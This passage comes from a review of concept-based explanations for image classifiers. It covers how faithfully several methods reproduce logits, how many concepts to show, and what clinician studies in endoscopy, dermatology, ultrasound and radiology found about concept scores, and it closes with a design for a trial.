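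The ranking of methods also depends on the network. On VGG11, an older photo classifier, the sparse autoencoder had a much lower logit error than ICE (0.47 against 3.58) but only a slightly lower probability error (0.567 against 0.616). ICE matched the top class far more often (93.7% of the time against 62.4%).

Results were similarly mixed on two other tasks. For a network that detects attributes in photos of faces, MCD's sums matched the network's answer 96.6% of the time and the sparse autoencoder's 81.9%, but CDISCO's and ConceptSHAP's matched close to 50% of the time. For a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's sums differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

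### Why the sums go wrong

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the errors. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, but the test applies those concepts to every image. Concepts learned from photos of chairs, for example, must also produce the right "chair" logit for a photo of a crab. They think this hurts CRAFT and ICE most, because those methods calculate concept amounts non-linearly. MCD and HU-MCD also use class-specific concepts, but do better because each concept covers several directions.

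The other reason is that most methods don't require their concepts to reproduce the logits. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE can reproduce them only by including a remainder that people can't interpret, and the benchmark leaves out MCD's remainder for that reason. *FACE* (2025), which the benchmark does not include, addresses this problem by adding a term to non-negative matrix factorisation that favours concepts that preserve the model's predictions.

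Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to find the concepts behind one class at a time, not to explain every logit, so testing those concepts on images of a different class goes beyond the method's purpose. But a prediction also depends on the logits of rival classes. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier chose "malignant" over "benign" needs an explanation of both logits.

The importances may be an even bigger problem. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated them from the model's last-layer weights, so the sums are in the same units as the logits. For CRAFT they used Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, and for ICE they used TCAV scores. We should not expect to get a logit by multiplying an amount of "saw blade" by its share of the variance. CRAFT's logit error was almost the same as the random explanation's, as we would expect if CRAFT's sums were far too small.

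Apart from the constant, CRAFT's sums also can't be negative, because concept amounts and Sobol indices can't be. This might explain why CRAFT agreed with the network on only 19.6% of the face attributes, well below chance. A sum that is never negative would nearly always mean a prediction of "present", and most attributes are absent from most faces.

A simple follow-up would replace CRAFT's importance scores with the right weights to show how much of the error comes from the scores. At the last layer, researchers can calculate the right weight for any concept by taking the dot product of its direction and the class weights. If "saw blade" has the direction (2, 1, 0) and the weights for "chain saw" are (2, 1, 1), each unit of blade adds 5 to the logit. If CRAFT did much better with these weights, its concepts would be sound and only its importance scores would be unsuitable for adding up.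 The benchmark result would still hold for the explanation users see, because they can't recover the output from the importance scores it gives them.

The comparison of five concepts per class is also not quite like for like. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts for all 101 classes together and could use any five of them for each image, while the class-specific methods had to use the same five for every image of a class.

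### Few concepts or faithful ones

Longer lists should be more faithful, but people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Earlier papers chose the number of concepts more or less arbitrarily, for example 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE. Kumar and Ahuja measured how SURF's errors changed as each method found more concepts on Caltech-101.

Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as concepts were added. Their gains soon levelled off, and that point is a sensible place to stop adding more. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two measures, so a longer list from one of these methods may give readers more work without a better explanation.

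The right number of concepts also depends on the network. Vielhaben and colleagues found that five concepts gave a completeness of 0.89 for one ResNet-50 and 0.49 for another that was trained differently. With 30 concepts, the second network's completeness was still lower than the first's with three.

The number of concepts can be a misleading measure of simplicity, because one concept may contain many directions. To reach a completeness of 0.5 on the second network, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts and PCA needed 146.7. But MCD's concepts averaged 44 directions each, or roughly 210 in total, so its shorter list was not a simpler description of the network. It may still be easier to understand if people can recognise each group of directions as one thing.

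Hossain and colleagues' classifier distinguished melanomas from moles with an AUC of 0.96 while using an average of only 2 of its 10 concepts. The dataset has 200 images, about 30 of them for testing, so the exact figure is uncertain. More importantly, each concept contributes a long list of features from the matching parts of the image rather than a single number, so two concept names and two importance scores leave out most of that information.

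In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keeping more of the top concepts brought the output closer to the original, and removing more of them changed it more. Almost any reasonable ranking would show this trend, so the comparison between shared and model-specific concepts is more informative. Concepts shared by several vision models did nearly as well as the full set, and much better than concepts found in only one model.

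A short list of concepts is less likely to mislead people if it also shows how much of the prediction the concepts leave unexplained. In the endoscopy example, a third line reading "unexplained: 8.5" would warn the doctor not to rely on the other two. MCD already calculates this figure at the last layer.

### Concepts in deeper parts of the network

SURF works only at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum. Earlier layers are often more interesting because concepts may blend together near the output, but several non-linear layers separate the concepts in those earlier layers from the prediction. A weighted sum could therefore fail even with the right concepts. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts can reproduce an output that is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise.

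The evidence so far suggests that explanations get less faithful further from the output. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* compared eight importance measures in four blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that, on average, they did best towards the end of the network. However, the study used deletion and related tests, so the objections to altered activations apply to it in full.

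*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) takes a more general approach. It asks how well any prediction rule could recover the model's output from the concept values. It also considers what happens when the rest of the network, $g$, runs on activations rebuilt from the concepts. If a change in the activations can change the output by at most $L$ times as much, then

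$$\lVert g(\hat a) - g(a) \rVert \le L\, \lVert \hat a - a \rVert$$

where $a$ stands for the original activations and $\hat a$ for the rebuilt ones. This is a real guarantee, but it may be too loose to help. If $L$ is 50 and the activations are off by 0.1, the logits could be off by as much as 5. The linear approximation that Vielhaben and colleagues suggest for earlier layers has its own weakness, because one that works for one image may not work for the next.

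Parchami-Araghi and colleagues get exact contributions at several layers by building the network for that purpose. For ordinary networks, researchers can test whether the concepts contain enough information by rebuilding the activations from the concepts alone, running the remaining layers and comparing every output with the original. They also need a separate test of whether the explanation itself is enough, in which they write down a rule that a person could follow, fix it in advance and use it to predict the model's outputs for new images.

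The second test must use new images, because a list of contributions can always be made to add up to the output for an image already seen. The rule might need a few interactions, such as "bleeding counts only if there is also a polyp". Both tests should include images from every class and a comparison with the same number of random concepts. If the concepts pass the first test but the rule fails the second, the network uses the listed concepts in a way the explanation does not capture.

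## Whether concept scores help clinicians

A concept score can be accurate, correctly named and complete without being useful to a doctor. Studies of whether explanations help have measured at least four different things. For an endoscopist who sees a "polyp" score next to a classifier's prediction, these are whether she likes having the score, whether she understands it well enough to say how the prediction would change if the score were lower, whether she makes more accurate diagnoses with it than with the prediction alone, and whether she notices more often when the classifier is wrong.

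An explanation can succeed on one of these and fail on another. One that made every prediction sound plausible would probably be popular, but it would increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

### What researchers have measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of five databases that found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input were used in 37 studies, examples such as similar cases in 11, and concepts in only 6. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the largest sample was 118 medical non-experts.

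They rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. These add up to 52, one more than the number of studies. Any study with fewer than 10 clinicians automatically counted as high risk, so the ratings partly reflect study size. The table covers only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
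| Usefulness, as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including catching errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Results were best when researchers asked clinicians whether the explanations were useful, and worst on safety, which few studies tested. The results for clinicians' decisions are probably inflated, because some studies compared doctors who had an AI system with doctors who had none. Any improvement in those studies could have come from the system's prediction rather than its explanation.

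Other reviews have found similarly little evidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026) counted 387 studies, only 17 of which reported evaluating the explanations rather than just presenting them.

### What clinicians like

Storås and colleagues sent a questionnaire about their endoscopy classifier to five experienced gastroenterologists, all familiar with machine learning. It included Grad-CAM maps, CRP maps for polyps and instruments, TCAV scores, and two kinds of summary from PCX, which groups similar predictions. The table gives the doctors' overall impressions of the three main methods and what each would prefer to receive.

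| Doctor | Grad-CAM maps | CRP maps | TCAV scores | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Grad-CAM |
| 2 | Positive | Negative | Positive | A PCX chart of the concepts behind typical predictions |
| 3 | Mixed | Positive | Negative | Grad-CAM or CRP, depending on the use |
| 4 | Negative | Negative | Negative | No explanation |
| 5 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together |

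The doctors thought CRP maps contained more information than Grad-CAM maps, but several saw this as a barrier to using them in the clinic. One suggestion was to merge the maps into a single image with a different colour for each concept. Doctor 3 would use Grad-CAM to find lesions and CRP to characterise them. Most of the doctors liked the plots of TCAV scores, though one found them too sparse and another wondered whether the scores would stay accurate with more concepts.

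Ud Din and colleagues report that these gastroenterologists explicitly preferred concept explanations to gradient-based ones for clinical relevance, but the study's table does not show this. Only one doctor chose a concept explanation outright, and concept methods appear in three of the five answers, the same number as Grad-CAM. CRP maps had fewer positive ratings than Grad-CAM maps.

Five people are too few to show what gastroenterologists in general prefer, but a larger survey also found little agreement. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2024), Hicks, Storås and colleagues showed 54 medical professionals ten cases, each with a Grad-CAM map and a SHAP map, and asked which map was more helpful. The professionals' agreement was 0.049, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

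In the largest of the six concept studies, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model that assesses whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. The model outlines the visible anatomy, then scores properties such as symmetry, magnification and how clearly the ends of the thigh bone appear. Clinicians from six hospitals (46 people, according to Ud Din and colleagues) looked at example images and judged the concept scores useful in 75.0% of cases and the outlines in 72.4%.

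Two experts also checked 120 images and agreed with the concept scores in 74.2% of cases. The study does not show whether other clinicians would have noticed the scores these experts thought were wrong. The model analysed recordings of real scans, but clinicians rated its explanations using prepared examples. Nobody tested whether the feedback led to better scans.

Neither the Storås study nor the Bashir study measured clinicians' diagnoses or how clinicians responded to wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues cite both as evidence that concept explanations support diagnosis without making doctors complacent, but that conclusion has very little support.

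### What clinicians understand

Wysocki and colleagues (2025) tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that the doctors often overestimated how well they understood it, according to Ud Din and colleagues. Many studies measure understanding only by asking people to rate an explanation's clarity, so their positive results may partly reflect the same overconfidence.

Concept scores could easily cause this problem, because a familiar word such as "polyp" next to a number looks self-explanatory. Storås and colleagues' questionnaire did not test whether the doctors misread the TCAV scores in any of the ways described earlier.

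Their results do show that a score can give false reassurance. The TCAV scores seemed to match the doctors' expectations, and one doctor thought such scores useful for checking whether the classifier uses the right patterns. But TCAV had found instruments insignificant, and the pasting test later showed that the classifier responded to insertion tubes.

A better test of understanding would be to have doctors predict what the classifier will do. They could study some explained cases, then look at a new frame and say whether the classifier's output would change if the polyp were smaller or the instrument were absent. Researchers could check the answers by running the classifier on edited versions of the frame.

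### What happens to diagnoses

The most detailed evidence on diagnoses comes from two studies of melanoma, neither of which is in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. For the earlier one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 14 dermatologists labelled 3,611 skin images with signs from a standard list, such as "grey patterns". A classifier trained to detect these signs diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs, and a mole otherwise. Its explanation names the signs and outlines them on the image.

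The study's 116 clinicians diagnosed images first with no help, then with the classifier's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% with no help, 72.3% with predictions and 73.2% with both. The gain from adding explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.34). When explanations were added, 52 clinicians became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same.

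The explanations had a clearer effect on clinicians' confidence and trust. Compared with predictions alone, confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and trust in the system by 18%. Confidence that grows faster than accuracy may not be a benefit, since a confident doctor may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Clinicians with more practice in dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying lens) tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Accuracy fell most among those who rarely practised it.

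The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025), used a more accurate classifier and showed dermatologists only the sign it was most confident about. It also tracked their eye movements as they diagnosed 16 images each. The result was more encouraging than before, as average balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013).

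Each dermatologist diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles, so one more correct diagnosis adds 6.25 percentage points. The average gain was less than half a correct diagnosis per person. Everyone saw the explanations on their second pass through the same images, so part of the gain could come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. That makes memory a less likely cause, but people can still do better on a second attempt at an image they have forgotten.

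The classifier had also changed. In the earlier study, it based the diagnosis on the signs. In the follow-up, a separate output produced the diagnosis, so the sign on the screen was not necessarily the reason for it. The explanation may still have helped by drawing attention to a real feature of the lesion, even if the diagnosis did not depend on that feature.

The most favourable of the smaller studies is *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023). It presents a system that explains its predictions with features from PI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. Ud Din and colleagues report that the system improved understanding, trust and the accuracy of PI-RADS scores in a test with seven radiologists. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging quotes Hamm and colleagues'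 suggestion that the visual feedback may also help doctors spot obvious mistakes by the model.

Ud Din and colleagues contrast this with two studies, each of 10 radiologists, that tried heatmaps for prostate MRI. The radiologists in one study rated the heatmaps poorly, and those in the other detected lesions no better with them. This suggests that concepts suit the task better, but the systems and study designs also differed. The radiologists' main complaint was that the heatmaps marked the wrong places, so more accurate heatmaps might have done better.

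Most of the improvement from an AI system seems to come from its predictions. The table compares three studies that added predictions first and then explanations. The figures for neurosurgeons come from the review by Ud Din and colleagues, and those for fetal age come from *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Task | Explanation | No AI | Predictions | Predictions and explanations |
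|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing melanoma, 116 clinicians | Concepts | 66.2% correct | 72.3% correct | 73.2% correct |
| Grading brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | Heatmaps | 82.5% correct | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
| Estimating fetal age, 10 clinicians | Typical examples | 23.5 days off | 15.7 days off | 14.3 days off |

In all three studies, about 85% of the total improvement came with the predictions, and none found a statistically significant further gain from explanations. The fetal-age study had the same ten clinicians throughout but used a statistical test meant for separate groups, which probably made a real effect harder to detect. But explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the small gains.

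### Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) studied a model that estimates whether a lung nodule is malignant. The model scores features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its margin is, and can also show a typical example for each score. The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions in their evaluation.

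Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's prediction, for another 12 they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and the examples. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each set.

When the model was right, the radiologists did better with more explanation. When it was wrong, feature scores alone barely changed their accuracy, but accuracy fell when they also saw the examples. Their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanations became fuller.

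This result is worrying but tentative. Each level of explanation was shown with different nodules, only six of which had wrong predictions, so a few hard cases could have produced the pattern. The radiologists also had to judge from a single flat image, whereas they normally scroll through a whole scan and know the patient's history. Gallée and colleagues think the resulting uncertainty may have made the radiologists easier to influence.

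This study tested concept scores and examples, so it is evidence against the kinds of explanation that Ud Din and colleagues favour in their review. They present it instead as evidence that heatmaps fail to prevent automation bias.

The earlier melanoma study's results are consistent with this. Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the classifier's wrong predictions without an explanation and 67.9% with one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.126), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 11 percentage points. Agreement with all predictions, right and wrong, rose significantly, from 77.1% to 79.5%.

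A rough calculation shows why more agreement might barely improve accuracy. Suppose the classifier was right on 80 of 100 images. Based on the agreement figures, explanations would then have led clinicians to accept about 1.4 more correct predictions and 1.0 more wrong ones, a net gain of about 0.4 correct diagnoses per 100 images.

In the explanation phase, clinicians could also see how confident the classifier was, but this did not help much either. Their average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones.

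Ud Din and colleagues describe a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in an explanation method cannot explain this result.

The two positive safety results in the review came from designs that make doctors compare alternatives. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Both studies were small, with 10 and 16 clinicians. Concept scores would fit the first design well, because several methods already calculate evidence against a prediction. A screen could list the signs that favour a serrated lesion next to those that favour a conventional polyp, and the doctor would weigh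 them.

### When the doctor and the model rely on different signs

Suppose a doctor and a classifier both diagnose melanoma. The doctor bases the diagnosis on the blood vessels, while the explanation attributes the classifier's diagnosis to grey patterns. The grey patterns may be a real sign of melanoma that the doctor missed, they may be linked to melanoma only by coincidence in the training data, or the explanation may be wrong. The doctor usually can't tell which.

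The gastroenterologists in the study by Storås and colleagues disagreed about how useful such comparisons are. One liked using heatmaps to check whether the doctor and the classifier focus on the same area. Another pointed out that classifiers may not interpret images as doctors do, so a mismatch could reduce trust in a correct prediction.

If doctors trusted the classifier only when its signs matched their own, it would influence them most when it confirmed what they already thought and least when it could add new information. But ignoring mismatches would defeat the purpose of explanations, since mismatches also help doctors notice when the classifier is responding to a ruler or a plaster.

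Mismatches are also very common. In the earlier melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of signs as twice the number of shared signs divided by the total number on both lists. If a clinician lists three signs and the classifier outputs two, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between a clinician and the classifier and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image, so clinicians differed from the classifier about as much as they differed from each other.

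The mismatches had little effect on trust. When clinicians and the classifier agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. Clinicians seem to care much more about whether the diagnosis matches theirs. Their average trust rating was 7.55 when the diagnoses matched and 4.80 when they did not.

Doctors do look more carefully when they disagree with the classifier's diagnosis. In the eye-tracking study, before dermatologists had seen any explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image when they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The gap was about the same size, so the prediction alone was enough to make dermatologists look more carefully when they disagreed.

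Developers could make a mismatch between the classifier's signs and the doctor's more informative by measuring how often the classifier is right with and without one. If the classifier is right 90% of the time when the signs match and 60% when they don't, a mismatch is a serious warning. If the figures are 90% and 88%, the doctor can mostly ignore it. The melanoma researchers already have the kind of data needed for this calculation.

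### Who should see the scores

The best argument for showing concept scores to clinicians is that doctors are trained to diagnose from named signs. An endoscopist can compare "pale surface, indistinct borders" with what she sees, whereas a red patch over a lesion gives her little to check. If she disagrees, she knows which sign she disputes, and with a concept bottleneck model she can correct its score and get a new prediction. Five of the six radiologists in the study by Gallée and colleagues thought feature scores helped them judge malignancy, and several described the scores as reminders of the criteria.

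The fetal scans are probably the best use of this kind, because the explanation suggests an action and the operator can immediately see whether it works. If the score for the ends of the thigh bone is low, the operator can move the probe and try again.

Others think developers, rather than clinicians, should use concept explanations. A developer has time to look at many explanations and can test a suspicion by editing images or switching off channels. Correcting one fault can benefit every patient. Storås and colleagues found the problem with insertion tubes this way, and with PCX they also found that their classifier used a small green inset from a device that tracks the endoscope's position. They conclude that the explanations are not ready for the clinic but are valuable to researchers and developers.

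Doctors can help develop models. The gastroenterologists noticed that PCX put polyps stained with blue dye in a separate group. One explained that computer systems often perform poorly when a polyp's appearance changes during a procedure, and may treat the same polyp as several. Even the doctor who wanted no explanations in the clinic thought PCX was useful for developing models.

The evidence for this view is mostly individual cases in which developers found a fault using concept explanations. None of the studies compared developers with and without these explanations, so it is unclear how many of the faults developers would have found anyway by testing the classifier on images from other hospitals.

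Busy clinicians may also be better off with only the prediction. An endoscopist must steer the camera, watch the screen and make decisions quickly, so anything extra on the screen competes for attention. Predictions alone seem to provide most of the benefit, and explanations may make wrong predictions more convincing. In a study of 28 clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as low risk, increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy and were harder to understand. Storås and colleagues add that if a classifier works for the right reasons, explaining each prediction may only be a distraction.

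That argument holds only if someone has checked the reasons beforehand. Predictions without explanations aren't safe either, since clinicians in the earlier melanoma study accepted 63% of the wrong ones. A sensible compromise would be to hide the concept scores during a procedure unless the doctor asks for them, and to make them available afterwards for reviewing difficult cases.

### A trial that would settle it

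A good trial would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. It could start with stored images and randomly assign gastroenterologists to four groups, all of which would see the same classifier's predictions. One group would see only the predictions, the second would also see Grad-CAM maps, and the third would also see concept scores. The fourth would see concept scores taken from a different image with the same prediction. If these mismatched scores helped just as much, the benefit could not come from the scores' information about the image.

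Using separate groups of doctors would avoid the problem of showing them explanations last. The researchers should report how often doctors agree with right predictions and, separately, with wrong ones, along with diagnostic accuracy, time per image and the results of a test of understanding. Some of the wrong predictions should come from known shortcuts, such as the insertion tube, because concept scores ought to be most useful in those cases.

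The trial would have to be much larger than most studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63% to 55% in how often doctors agree with wrong predictions, it would need about 590 judgements of those predictions per group if every judgement were independent. Judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike, so with 20 wrong predictions per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 1,700, or 85 doctors per group. If the classifier were wrong 12% of the time, as the endoscopy classifier was on images from other collections, each doctor would have to judge about 170 images to see 20 wrong predictions.

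If concept scores passed this test, the next step would be a randomised trial during real colonoscopies. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe several trials that could serve as templates. One compared colonoscopy with and without AI assistance in 12 English hospitals. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 56.6% of patients with AI assistance and 48.4% without it. A trial of concept scores would use AI assistance in every colonoscopy and add the scores in half of them.

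A trial of concept scores should include many hospitals. In one single-centre trial, AI assistance reduced the proportion of stomach tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants in 24 hospitals found no significant increase in detected tumours, and procedures took longer. A trial of concept scores should therefore record procedure time and unnecessary removals as well as correct diagnoses. It should run long enough to show whether doctors learn when to distrust the classifier or stop reading the scores.

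Testing whether concept explanations help developers requires a separate experiment. Researchers could plant known faults in several classifiers, give some teams concept explanations and others only standard tests, and count the faults each team finds and corrects.

Hospitals would have good reason to show doctors concept scores if doctors who saw them accepted fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones, and did better than doctors who saw mismatched scores. If diagnoses stayed the same and procedures took longer, it would be better to show the scores only to developers.
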